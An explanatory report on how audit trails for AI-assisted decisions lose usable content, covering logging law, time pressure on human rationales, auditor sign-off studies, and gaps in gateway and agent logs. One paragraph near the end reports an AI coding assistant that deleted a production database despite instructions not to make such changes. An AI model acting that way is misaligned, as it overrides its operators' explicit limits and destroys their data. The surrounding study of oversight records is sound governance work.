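# Audit trails for AI-assisted decisions: how they degrade and how to test whether a decision can still be reconstructed

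## What the record of an AI-assisted decision must contain

An audit trail is the linked, time-stamped set of records for one decision. Accountants, hospitals and public offices kept such trails long before AI, so that someone who wasn't there could later check what happened. In an AI-assisted decision, software produces an output about a case, such as a score or a recommendation, and a person who remains responsible for the outcome sees that output or acts on it. The trail must then include the software's input and output, the version of the system in use, what the person did, and the person's reasons.

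An audit trail is usually needed months after the decision, when an applicant complains, a regulator asks questions, or a manager wants to know whether the model or the staff went wrong. By then the staff may have forgotten the case, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions on personal loans every month. A scoring model reads each application, estimates the chance that the applicant will default, and recommends approval if that chance is below 25% and a decline otherwise. An employee called an underwriter then approves or declines the loan. The underwriter usually follows the recommendation (an acceptance). In one case, the model estimates a 31% risk and recommends a decline, but the underwriter approves the loan (an override). She does so because the applicant's average income looks low only as a result of seven months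 of parental leave in the past year, and a letter from his employer shows that he is back on full salary.

Eighteen months later he stops paying, and an internal reviewer who has never met the underwriter opens the file. The reviewer wants to work out, from the records alone, what she decided, on what basis and why. This is called reconstruction, and its success depends almost entirely on what went into the file on the day of the decision.

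### What goes into the file

| Element | In the lender's case | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application data as the model received them, including average income over twelve months | Software |
| AI output | Default risk of 31%, recommendation to decline | Software |
| Model version and settings | The version number of the scoring model, the 25% cut-off | Software |
| What the reviewer saw | The screen with the score and recommendation, the employer's letter | Software, if somebody built it to |
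| Action | Approval, against the recommendation | The underwriter acts, software stores it |
| Rationale | Parental leave explains the low average, the letter confirms full salary | The underwriter |
| Responsible person | The underwriter's staff number, her authority to approve a loan of this size | Software, from her login |
| Times | Output at 10:42, approval at 10:51 | Software |

Software can record nearly all of this automatically, but the underwriter has to write the rationale herself, because only she knows why she decided as she did.

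In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, independent researcher Solozobov (2026) proposes a schema for these elements, a fixed list of fields for each decision that software can check for gaps. Each input has a field for its value, one for the system that supplied it, and one for that system's version at the time. By default, the schema stores inputs that identify a person as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a stored document hasn't changed, but can't read an applicant's income from it, so the lender still has to keep the original for as long as the hash.

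Settings are easy to forget because they often sit outside the model. The lender's 25% cut-off is a business rule, and the credit department can raise it to 30% without touching the model. If it did so between March and April, an applicant with a 28% risk would get a recommendation to decline in March and to approve in April from the same model version. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a similar case from fraud detection, in which a payment goes through without review because it scores 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator can't tell from a record of the score alone whether the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment.

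The record must also contain what the reviewer saw, which is not the same as what the model received. The underwriter read the employer's letter, which was not given to the model. The record must also show how the screen presented the output. An underwriter who approved the loan after seeing "31%, cut-off 25%" knew she was exceeding the limit by six percentage points, whereas one who saw only a red "Decline" could not tell how close the case was. Solozobov's core schema has fields for the model's input and output but none for what the screen showed. This looks like an omission for any system in which a person makes the final decision.

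When a person overrides a model output, the record fails the schema check unless it contains the original output, the new output, the time, the person and a rationale. The schema also has a field for how long the person took to act after seeing the original output.

The schema requires much less when the underwriter accepts the model's recommendation. If the lender logs an acceptance as a model decision without an override, neither a name nor a reason is required. The lender could instead log every case as a human decision, which makes both mandatory. Solozobov also allows a "lightweight" record for high-volume, low-stakes decisions, with only ten required fields. These include an identifier, the output, the time and whether an override took place, but not the inputs or the model version. A lender that used this tier for all its acceptances could pass every automatic check and still be unable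 to find out which model it had used. Those acceptances would include the applicants most likely to complain, the ones the underwriter turned down on the model's advice.

### Logs and audit trails

From here on, "log" means only the part of the trail that software writes automatically. Logs are usually long, but they don't include the underwriter's reasons, so they aren't the whole trail. Most organisations also have more than one log.

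At the lender, the scoring service and the program that applies the cut-off keep separate logs. The loan system stores the approval and the underwriter's note, and the employer's letter sits in a document archive with its own deletion schedule. Solozobov calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem". Tools for machine learning, business rules and system monitoring each write their own records, with no requirement that those records share a reference to the decision. He looked at more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered all the layers. He was arguing for his own format, so his choice of categories calls for some caution, but the problem he describes is plausible. Even four complete logs don't form an audit trail if they have no common case number, and the easiest fix is to have every system write the same decision identifier.

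Existing records also have to stay unchanged. In Solozobov's design, each record includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an entry later visibly breaks the chain. Later information, such as the applicant's default, goes into a new record that points back to the old one. This protects against tampering but doesn't help if a record was already empty or wrong when the system sealed it.

### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

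Two other activities look like reconstruction, and organisations sometimes offer them in its place.

Replay means running the stored input through the AI system again to check whether it gives the same output. If the lender still has the application data and the old model version, it can do this and get 31% again. This confirms that the log has the right score but doesn't explain the underwriter's decision. According to Solozobov, many logging systems store enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it, because they don't record whether the right data were available, whether the model suited the purpose, or whether the conditions for an override had been met. A lender that has deleted the old model can't replay anything, but a reviewer could still reconstruct the case from a good file.

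Explaining the model is a separate task, which requires showing why it gave this application 31% and not 22%. Solozobov argues that logging cannot do this for neural networks and similar systems, because they don't record which rules were applied or which alternatives were considered. A record can show the circumstances of the output, including which model ran, on what data, with what confidence, and under whose authority somebody used the result.

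That is a big concession, but it makes the task manageable. The lender's reviewer doesn't need to understand how the model works to establish that the underwriter saw a score of 31%, read a letter that wasn't among the model's inputs, and approved the loan within her authority. If the complaint were that the model discriminates against parents, the file on this one loan wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to examine the model itself.

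The lender's model is an older kind that gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the stored output may be the only proof of what the person saw. Decisions made with AI agents, which split a task into steps and hand some of them to other software, are harder still to reconstruct. Solozobov rated how many of his six groups of fields each type of system can fill completely by design. Rule-based programs can fill five, models combined with business rules (roughly what the lender has) three, a machine-learning model alone one, and agents none without extra instrumentation. He based these ratings on reasoning about how such systems work and did not measure any real ones. The ranking seems right, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

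### Compliance evidence and governance evidence

To show that overrides are under control, the lender's head of compliance could produce a policy requiring a reason for every override, certificates showing that all underwriters took the training, and a monthly report in which 100% of overrides carry a reason code. These documents may all be accurate, but they don't help the reviewer with the parental-leave case if the code on that file is "07: other".

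Solozobov distinguishes compliance evidence, which shows that people followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets somebody reconstruct the decision process and judge whether it was adequate to the risks. He holds that governance evidence needs three properties together, and the lender's file shows what each of them adds.

A decision is reconstructable if an outsider can work out what happened from the records. The decision in the file with code 07 can be partly reconstructed, because the file shows the score, the approval, the person and the time.

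Evaluability means that the outsider can also judge whether the decision was made properly. Code 07 doesn't make this possible, but a note about parental leave would if the reviewer could still check the letter in the archive and the file showed that the underwriter had the authority to override the score.

Contemporaneity means that the record dates from the time of the decision. A brief sentence the underwriter wrote at 10:51 that day is better evidence than even an excellent two-page memo written after the default, because by then the underwriter knows the outcome and has a reason to look careful.

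Solozobov's larger claim is that when decisions get faster, more numerous and more opaque, governance evidence decays while the compliance paperwork continues as before. Documentation degradation is a good name for this process, in which an audit trail gradually loses its usable content while the recording procedure appears to continue. He presents this as theory, developed with fraud detection and regulatory compliance in mind, and leaves testing it to future work. The distinction between the two kinds of evidence is therefore useful for sorting documents, but the claim about decay needs support from other sources.

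He also acknowledges that, whatever fields a record includes, trace data alone can't show whether an override reflected real judgement or was a formality. A complete record gives the reviewer the means to judge, but the verdict may still be unfavourable.

*Legally Defensible AI Governance That Can Stand Up to Scrutiny*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, says that organisations readily claim their AI is governed but lose confidence when somebody asks for evidence of which version was used in a specific decision, what the inputs were and who owned the outcome. The "proof drill" in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) turns that request into an exercise for an independent reviewer. Financial auditors already hold their working papers to a similar standard.

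### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on the provider of an AI system, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. If the lender buys its scoring model, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess the creditworthiness of individuals (Annex III).

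According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This covers events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (picking a face out of a crowd, for instance), and these include the identity of the people who verified a result. The text doesn't require logs to be tamper-resistant, though Solozobov reads it that way and such a requirement would be sensible.

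Under Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, which reprints the official text, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives deployers the same minimum in paragraph 6, and adds that financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months would be too short in the parental-leave case, where the trouble started after eighteen. A lender that considers its system's purpose should choose a much longer period without being told to.

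Article 14 covers human oversight. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and monitor how it runs. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as the law firm activeMind.legal words it, and to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system. So the underwriter must have the power to approve the loan against the model's advice.

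None of these four articles requires her to record her reason. Article 12 covers the events that software records, Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping those records, and Article 14 covers what a person must be able to do. A system could log the score, the override and the time to the millisecond, keep everything for ten years, and satisfy the logging duty with an empty rationale field. Other rules, including financial regulation, may well require a reason, and the lender's own policy can too. But an organisation that bases its audit trail only on the AI Act's logging duty will probably have an accurate history of its software and very little information about its staff.

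These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 is unchanged.

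The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using its scoring model in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore stay outside the logging duty indefinitely. If the lender retrains the model, the exemption will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant design change.

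Two technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, refers to it, according to the German engineering association VDE. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished, with ISO/IEC 24970 at its final draft and prEN 18229-1 at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment. A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still shows the European standard as under development.

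iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the first deadline. Publication won't be quite enough, either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews a finished standard, and only a reference in the EU's Official Journal gives the companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the Act.

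The draft is better than the Act on one point that matters to the lender. Where a possible harm is irreversible, providers would have to ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft adds little about human reasons. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", so that an authority or the provider can check that the system ran as intended. That definition does not cover the underwriter's thinking about parental leave. Another part of the series, prEN 18229-3, will deal with human oversight, and Portail Qualité lists it as under development too.

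## How time and volume pressure thin out what people write down

The underwriter's note about parental leave takes time to write on the day of the decision, but it benefits somebody else, perhaps eighteen months later and perhaps never. The applicant is waiting for an answer and the underwriter's manager counts finished cases, but nobody is waiting for the note. If she leaves it out, the loan still goes through with no immediate harm. So when she runs short of time, the note is the easiest thing to drop.

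### A day with 120 cases

Suppose an underwriter has 420 working minutes a day and handles 60 applications, which allows 7 minutes for each. Reading the application, the score and any documents takes 3 minutes, leaving 4 for thinking, deciding and writing. Then the lender cuts its team from eight underwriters to four, while the same 10,000 applications arrive every month. Each underwriter now handles about 120 a day, at 3.5 minutes each. Reading still takes 3 minutes, so only half a minute remains to think, decide and write.

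The workload has doubled, but the time left after reading has shrunk to an eighth, because each case takes as long to read as before. With n cases a day and r minutes of reading per case, the time left per case is 420/n − r. For r = 3 this gives:

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Minutes left after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
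| 140 | 3 | 0 |

A manager who raises the target from 100 cases to 120 probably doesn't notice that the extra 20% of work takes up more than half of the remaining time.

Someone who types 40 words a minute can write 20 words in half a minute, and "low average due to parental leave, letter confirms full salary" has only ten. But the underwriter also has to make her decision in that half minute, and the parental-leave case needed longer. She took nine minutes from score to approval, more than two and a half times the allowance for one application at the higher rate.

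In practice she wouldn't spread her time evenly. After reading 120 applications, she has 60 minutes left in the day to write notes. If she overrides the model in 12 cases and spends 3 minutes on each note, the other 108 share 24 minutes, or about 13 seconds apiece. Her notes on the acceptances will then contain no real reasons. She also saves almost three minutes each time she accepts the model's answer instead of overriding it. Time pressure can therefore change the decision as well as the note, and a later reviewer would see only that overrides had become rarer.

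The time limit alone doesn't mean that the underwriter will cut her notes first. She could skim each application in 2 minutes and keep a minute and a half for writing. But she has more reason to cut the notes, because careless reading can lead to a bad loan or a complaint, while a missing note usually has no consequences for her. This argument about incentives still needs evidence.

### Shortcuts that leave the fields full

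An empty reason field is at least easy to spot. Many organisations therefore make the field mandatory, and people who don't have time to write a reason fill it some other way.

When time is short, the easiest way to record a reason is to leave the default alone. Suppose a loan system opens every case with "meets lending criteria" already in the reason field. An underwriter with four minutes to spare might replace it with a better reason, but one with half a minute won't. An automatic check will pass the record because the field is filled. Unless the software also logs whether the underwriter changed the field, a reviewer can't tell if she chose those words or never looked at them.

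In a batch approval, the underwriter ticks forty low-risk applications on a list and accepts them all with one click, which saves her up to 140 minutes. The software writes forty records, all with the same reason and timestamped to the same second. This may be a sensible way to handle simple cases if the records are labelled as a batch approval. If they aren't, the trail appears to contain forty decisions when the underwriter only decided that the list looked fine.

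Some people put off writing down their reasons. Suppose the underwriter works from nine to five with an hour for lunch and approves the parental-leave loan at 10:51. At 120 cases a day, she will handle nearly 90 more that day. If she writes her notes at five, she'll probably remember the parental leave because it was unusual. She is much less likely to remember why she accepted the model's advice on an ordinary application half an hour later. Her notes will be partly guesswork, and if the system stamps them with the time of the decision instead of the time of writing, they will look as if she wrote them when she made the decision.

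Habit can also make reviews less careful. An underwriter who agrees with 57 of the 60 recommendations she gets each day learns that she could have accepted those 57 without reading them. After some months she may well read less, but the file won't show it, because a considered acceptance and a habitual one leave the same record. This habit can form without time pressure, so giving her fewer cases might not solve the problem.

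The lender in this example is invented, and how often people really take such shortcuts has to be measured. Researchers have surveyed financial auditors for almost fifty years about a closely related shortcut, signing for work that nobody did.

### Auditors who sign for steps they skipped

A financial auditor signs off each required step of an audit programme in the working papers, such as comparing a sample of invoices with delivery notes. Premature sign-off means signing before completing the step. The signature looks the same either way, so a premature sign-off is more like a form field left at its default value than an empty one.

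According to Bernardi and Arnold's *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Rhode found in 1978 that most public accountants in the United States had at some time signed off a required step without performing it. His sample of 1,526 was the largest among the 22 studies that Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues reviewed in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (2002).

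Later surveys produced very different percentages. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) drew on questionnaires from 409 people at the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms. According to a review by Arnold and colleagues, about 58% had signed off early at some point in their careers, yet 85% did so never, very rarely or rarely. Both figures can be true if many auditors have done it once or twice and few do it regularly. The review also cites McNair's 1991 survey of 150 junior accountants, in which 20.7% admitted to it, and a 1997 survey of 119 senior auditors by Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, in which 78% admitted to it within the past year. Arnold and colleagues think the problem may have been getting worse, but the surveys differ too much in whom they asked, and about what period, to show a trend.

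Auditors commonly cite time pressure as a reason for premature sign-off, but they also cite the belief that the work is unimportant or the risk is low. Willett and Page asked 112 British auditors in 1996 why they had considered irregular methods that could lead to premature sign-off. Budget pressure was cited by 60.5%, unimportant work by 41.1% and boring work by 30.3% (respondents could evidently give more than one reason). Raghunathan's respondents most often named time limits and the belief that the step wasn't essential. The senior staff were the most likely to sign early, usually because they considered the risk low.

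Surveys like these can't separate lack of time from the belief that a note is pointless. The two probably work together, since people who are short of time drop what seems pointless. The difference still matters to the lender. More staff would help if its underwriters skip notes on acceptances because they have only half a minute, but would change little if they skip them because they think nobody will ever need a reason for following the model.

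A more recent British survey gives a milder picture. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, gave 167 questionnaires to auditors of all ranks at the Big Four firms and got 145 usable ones back. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They had no clear opinion on whether auditors sign off steps early without mentioning what they left out, and they mostly denied that auditors record steps as done when they weren't. But they agreed that premature sign-off happens mainly in low-risk areas, and that meeting tight deadlines involves breaches of the code of conduct.

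One senior auditor in that survey described almost the same problem as the lender's, writing that the time booked for an audit usually covers only the fieldwork and leaves out "documenting and wrapping up the file". An audit manager added that the amount of documentation the firm's method requires may push juniors into signing early. Requiring more documentation without allowing more time for it could therefore lower its quality.

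All these figures are self-reports of behaviour that can get people fired. In McNair's survey, people tended to admit more often to things their firms punished less severely. Unreported hours carried no penalty, and 62.7% admitted to working them, compared with the 20.7% who admitted to premature sign-off, which could lead to dismissal. Bernardi and Arnold point to an older study in which respondents said they would be less likely to cut corners than the typical assistant, which can't have been true of all of them.

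Bernardi and Arnold tried to get around this by asking about somebody else. They gave 494 managers and senior auditors at five large American firms a scenario in which a colleague needs more time for a task and the supervisor refuses it. The respondents estimated how likely the colleague was to respond in each of four ways. On average, they put the likelihood of finishing the work and reporting all the extra hours at 32.8%, and of finishing it and reporting only some of them at 41.3%. The other two responses, reporting none of the extra hours and signing off with the work unfinished, made up the remaining 26% or so.

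The researchers also randomly varied the story. When the colleague had a history of missing time budgets, readers expected more hidden hours but no more premature sign-off. Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern among 200 partners and managers in seven European countries. Nehme and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan, which found that premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell again when they became very tight. More pressure therefore doesn't always lead to more premature sign-off, and these auditors seem to work hidden hours before they resort to it.

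Arnold and colleagues explain that hidden hours lead planners to set the next budget too low, which makes it harder to meet. The same could happen at the lender. If its underwriters finish their notes unpaid after five o'clock, a target of 120 cases a day looks feasible, and management has no reason to lower it until people stop staying late.

None of these auditors used AI to make decisions. Their steps took longer than a loan decision, and a false signature could end a career. An underwriter who leaves a stock phrase in a reason field risks much less. McNair's pattern therefore suggests that thin reasons are more common in AI-assisted work than premature sign-off is in auditing, but this is inferred rather than measured.

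### Compliance documents in the car industry

Car makers and their suppliers have to document that parts and vehicles meet the rules. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) collects thirteen failures of this documentation that came to light between 2012 and 2024. It attributes them partly to companies assigning too few people, when capacity is tight, to paperwork that nobody can see in the finished car, even though the car can't go on sale without it.

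Some of the companies gave similar explanations. Suzuki cited its workload. At Daihatsu, an outside panel found 174 irregularities across 64 models and blamed rigid schedules and the pressure to pass tests at the first attempt. Akio Toyoda of Toyota acknowledged that short deadlines had burdened the final certification stage. One of Toyota's irregularities fits this explanation well. The rules called for a pedestrian-protection test at an impact angle of 50 degrees, but Toyota submitted development data from a harsher test at 65 degrees. A company would hardly do that to hide a weak car, but it might well do it to save time, since it already had the data.

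Other cases were plain fraud, and Deka and Sarkar don't claim that pressure explains everything. In assigning causes to the Japanese cases, they cited volume and deadline pressure, bad incentives, and deliberate concealment three times each. They also say that thirteen cases "support a reading, not a statistic". Both work for a company that develops software for processing compliance documents, so they have an interest in the diagnosis.

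They found that routine review of the documents had uncovered none of the thirteen failures. Companies reported seven themselves, regulators found two, customers or other outsiders found two, and the last two came out through an accident investigation and an internal escalation. This is partly a selection effect, because problems that routine checks catch early rarely become public scandals. It is still a warning for the lender, whose automatic checks would accept "07: other" every time.

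### A reason for "no" but none for "yes"

A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) has this kind of imbalance in its screens. It recommends people for steps in immigration enforcement, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. IPIC follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning, so it is much simpler than current AI systems, but the official is in the same position as the lender's underwriter.

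Most of what outsiders know about the screens comes from training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom-of-information requests. In a complaint based largely on these manuals, the London charity Privacy International (2025) describes what officials must do to accept or reject a recommendation. An official who rejects one must pick a reason from a drop-down menu and can add an explanation in an optional box. The Home Office blacked out every menu option except "reason not listed" before releasing the manuals. The official must also update other systems so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. An official who accepts a recommendation gives no reason. In the part of the tool that prepares people's removal from the country, officials have 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance.

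According to the manuals, the reasons for rejections are meant to help find faults in the rules and the data. That makes sense for the people who maintain the tool, because they learn little about faults from acceptances. But rejection reasons are of little use to somebody facing removal, who wants to know why an official agreed. Solozobov's schema has the same gap for acceptances.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when that is so much less work. The complaint cites the Home Office's evaluation of the pilot, which noted a higher acceptance rate than under the previous system. The evaluation also noted that officials chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often, and it recommended a better list of reasons. Privacy International couldn't establish whether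 the Home Office ever made that change.

The higher acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, because IPIC may have made better recommendations than the old system. A fair test would compare the current screens with a version that requires a reason for both choices. The overuse of "not listed" is more relevant to record-keeping, because many officials chose the one option that gave no reason even when the tool required one. They may have been in a hurry, or the right reason may not have been on the list.

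In Privacy International's (2025) announcement of the complaint, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents people in such cases, says that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons and that Home Office records lack detail. He has seen real files, but he speaks for one side and doesn't say how many cases this affects.

Before the complaint, the Home Office had set out its position in a dispute over how much of the manuals it had to publish. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recorded that position in its *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff are encouraged to reject any that aren't appropriate. The department said it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger anything by itself,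 because an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

If officials also record their reasons in that main system, IPIC's missing field matters much less, though Bloom's remark about thin records suggests that they don't always do so. The statement about targets also leaves a gap, because an office with no target for acceptances can still expect a certain number of cases a day. As the lender's arithmetic shows, the number of cases is enough to stop people from writing down their reasons.

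The regulator accepted the Home Office's account in November 2024, but only to decide whether the department could keep parts of the manuals secret. It didn't rule on whether IPIC complies with data protection law. Privacy International raised that question in a complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with IPIC and a second tool. The regulator is investigating, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), listed no outcome as of 30 May 2026.

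### Forty-five times as much code

At AI companies, the amount of work that people could be asked to approve has grown far more than the lender's caseload. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, based on that filing, that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Anthropic filed an amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 2 November. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the amended version says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

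An engineer who spent 20 minutes a day in 2024 rereading her own code before submitting it would need 15 hours a day to reread 45 times as much at the same speed. She may instead read faster, read only the risky parts, leave much of the checking to other software, or approve the code without reading it.

The automatic part of the trail probably stays complete despite this growth. Programmers' version-control software stores every change with its time and the account that submitted it, however many changes there are. The human reasons are probably recorded less reliably. Claude can write both a change and its description, so even a detailed description may contain none of the engineer's own thinking.

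Anthropic's figures measure the volume of code. They don't measure how many changes engineers approve, how long they review each one, or whether they record why they approved it. The same volume could come from one enormous change or hundreds of small ones. The figures therefore don't show whether engineers are writing down less.

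## How automatic logs lose information

The lender's logs lose information just as the underwriters' notes do, even though software doesn't run short of time. Usually nobody notices until a reviewer needs the missing part.

Suppose the lender adds a second AI system, a language model that it rents from a vendor over the internet. The model reads the documents attached to each application and writes a short summary for the underwriter. In March it summarises one applicant's employment contract and writes that the job ends in June, and the underwriter declines the loan. Fourteen months later the applicant complains that his job was permanent, and a reviewer has to find out whether the model misread the contract or the applicant sent the wrong one.

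### Where the record of one decision can break

The reviewer starts with the input. The loan system has a single field for the type of contract, and a colleague changed it from "temporary" to "permanent" in July. The March log contains only the applicant's number, so the reviewer looks him up and gets the July value. The underwriter now seems to have turned down a permanent employee for having a temporary job. The lender could have prevented this by copying the input into the log on the day of the decision, or by numbering each version of the data and logging the version number.

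Then the reviewer checks which model wrote the summary. The log contains only the general name that the lender's software used to request it, which always refers to the vendor's latest version. The vendor has replaced the model several times since March, so the name no longer identifies the one that read the contract. PayPal avoids part of this problem with a gateway, a program through which its staff and applications reach models from many vendors. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway records both the name the caller used and the model it referred to.

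Even an exact model name in a log can be wrong if a company buys access through a reseller. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial services that resell models from several vendors. They trained classifiers to recognise each model by its answers to 55 test questions. When they queried the vendor directly, the classifier attributed 97% of GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. The share was 13% at one reseller, 35% at another and above 90% at four others. A low share suggests that the reseller delivered a different model, in which case the customer's log would still list GPT-5. It doesn't prove this, because the classifier uses only the answers.

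The reviewer also needs the text that the model received, including the lender's instructions and the contract. Piernot and Ana Jankov write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings that shaped the result. They give no figures for how often this happens. PayPal's usage record lists the caller, the model, the amount of text processed, the cost and the outcome, but not the text. That is enough to charge departments for their use, and the applications behind the gateway may keep the text. With a usage record alone, the lender's reviewer could show that the model ran in March and what it cost, but not what text it received.

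The stored prompt may also differ from what reached the model. Lin and colleagues held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference and later changed it. At the end, GPT-4o gave the right preference in all five attempts on the vendor's own service, but in only two through one reseller. The reseller may have silently shortened the conversation or used a weaker model, and the test couldn't show which. A customer's log would contain the full conversation either way.

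If the text does exist somewhere, the reviewer has to find it. PayPal's gateway gives each request its own number and ignores any number the caller supplies, so that nobody can corrupt the count. If an application doesn't save the gateway's number with its own case number, a reviewer has to match the two records by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of requests arrive in the same second. The gateway's engineers also found that the proxy software underneath it silently dropped extra fields unless they had explicitly allowed them. Every column that depended on those fields was empty, and the engineers discovered this only by testing the whole system.

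A reviewer can use an audit trail to answer a question only while every record needed for the answer still exists. The lender might keep the gateway log for 30 days, the application log for six months and the loan file for seven years. Each period may be reasonable on its own, but when the reviewer investigates the complaint after fourteen months, only the loan file is left.

Piernot and Jankov point out that the company using an AI system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer can each hold a piece of the evidence, and that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the piece it needs. The lender can ask the vendor which model ran in March, but the vendor may have deleted that information or may refuse to share it. Customers also can't easily tell whether a vendor's log is complete. In August 2025 Microsoft closed a gap that had let Microsoft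 365 Copilot use a file without naming it in the audit log, as Office 365 for IT Pros confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Microsoft reportedly did not notify customers (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*).

### What agent toolkits record

Developers usually build AI agents with a toolkit that automatically records the agent's steps. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, May 2026), a pilot study, examined what a reader could recover from records in six formats. These were the formats of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use for Claude, OpenAI's Agents toolkit, Google's Vertex Agent Engine (which uses OpenTelemetry), and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

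He ran one example from each through his own software, which sorts the evidence into seven properties.

| Property | Complete in | Partial or missing in |
|---|---|---|
| Action the agent took | All six | None |
| Inputs | Five | Partial in MCP |
| Operator identity: for whom the agent acted | Five | Missing in MCP |
| Authorisation: what the agent was allowed to do | Five | Missing in OpenTelemetry |
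| Policy basis: which rule applied | Bedrock, LangSmith, OpenAI | Missing in Claude tool use, OpenTelemetry and MCP |
| State after the action | Bedrock, Claude tool use, OpenAI | Missing in LangSmith and OpenTelemetry, partial in MCP |
| Reasoning trace: the model's deliberation before acting | None | Not open to inspection in any of the six |

Somebody wrote these examples by hand to demonstrate the software, with invented identifiers and times, so they aren't production traces. The Bedrock example has a complete policy basis because it includes a step that names "refund-policy-v3". If its writer had left that step out, the table would show a gap. The results therefore can't be used to rank the toolkits. A company could do better than the examples by adding its own fields, or worse if it removes sensitive data.

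The most consistent result is that the logs lack a reasoning trace, though this depends partly on a strict definition. Solozobov counts only the model's own deliberation, not the records some toolkits keep of which tool the agent selected. Even if a log included the model's written reasoning, that reasoning might not be reliable evidence.

He also applied the method to a real incident from July 2025, when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. From public reports, he could establish what the assistant did and for whom, but not which policy applied or what it had permission to do. Replit's internal records may contain more, so this shows only what outsiders could learn. But a lender whose agent collected documents and drafted decisions could face the same problem if its logs recorded every action but not the rule behind it.

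### When recording stops and decisions continue

Sometimes the software writes no log entry at all. Many systems answer the user first and write the log in the background, so that a slow or broken log doesn't delay the answer. If logging stops, these systems keep making decisions without recording them, which engineers call "failing open". A system that "fails closed" stops making decisions when it can't record them.

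PayPal's gateway uses both approaches. It rejects a request if it can't check whether the caller may use a model, but it lets requests through if its monitoring fails, so that the failure doesn't interrupt service. The first version kept usage records in a queue in memory before sending them on. Sasidharan and colleagues report that it silently lost records when the queue was full, when repeated attempts to send them failed, when a server process shut down, and when a user disconnected before the answer ended.

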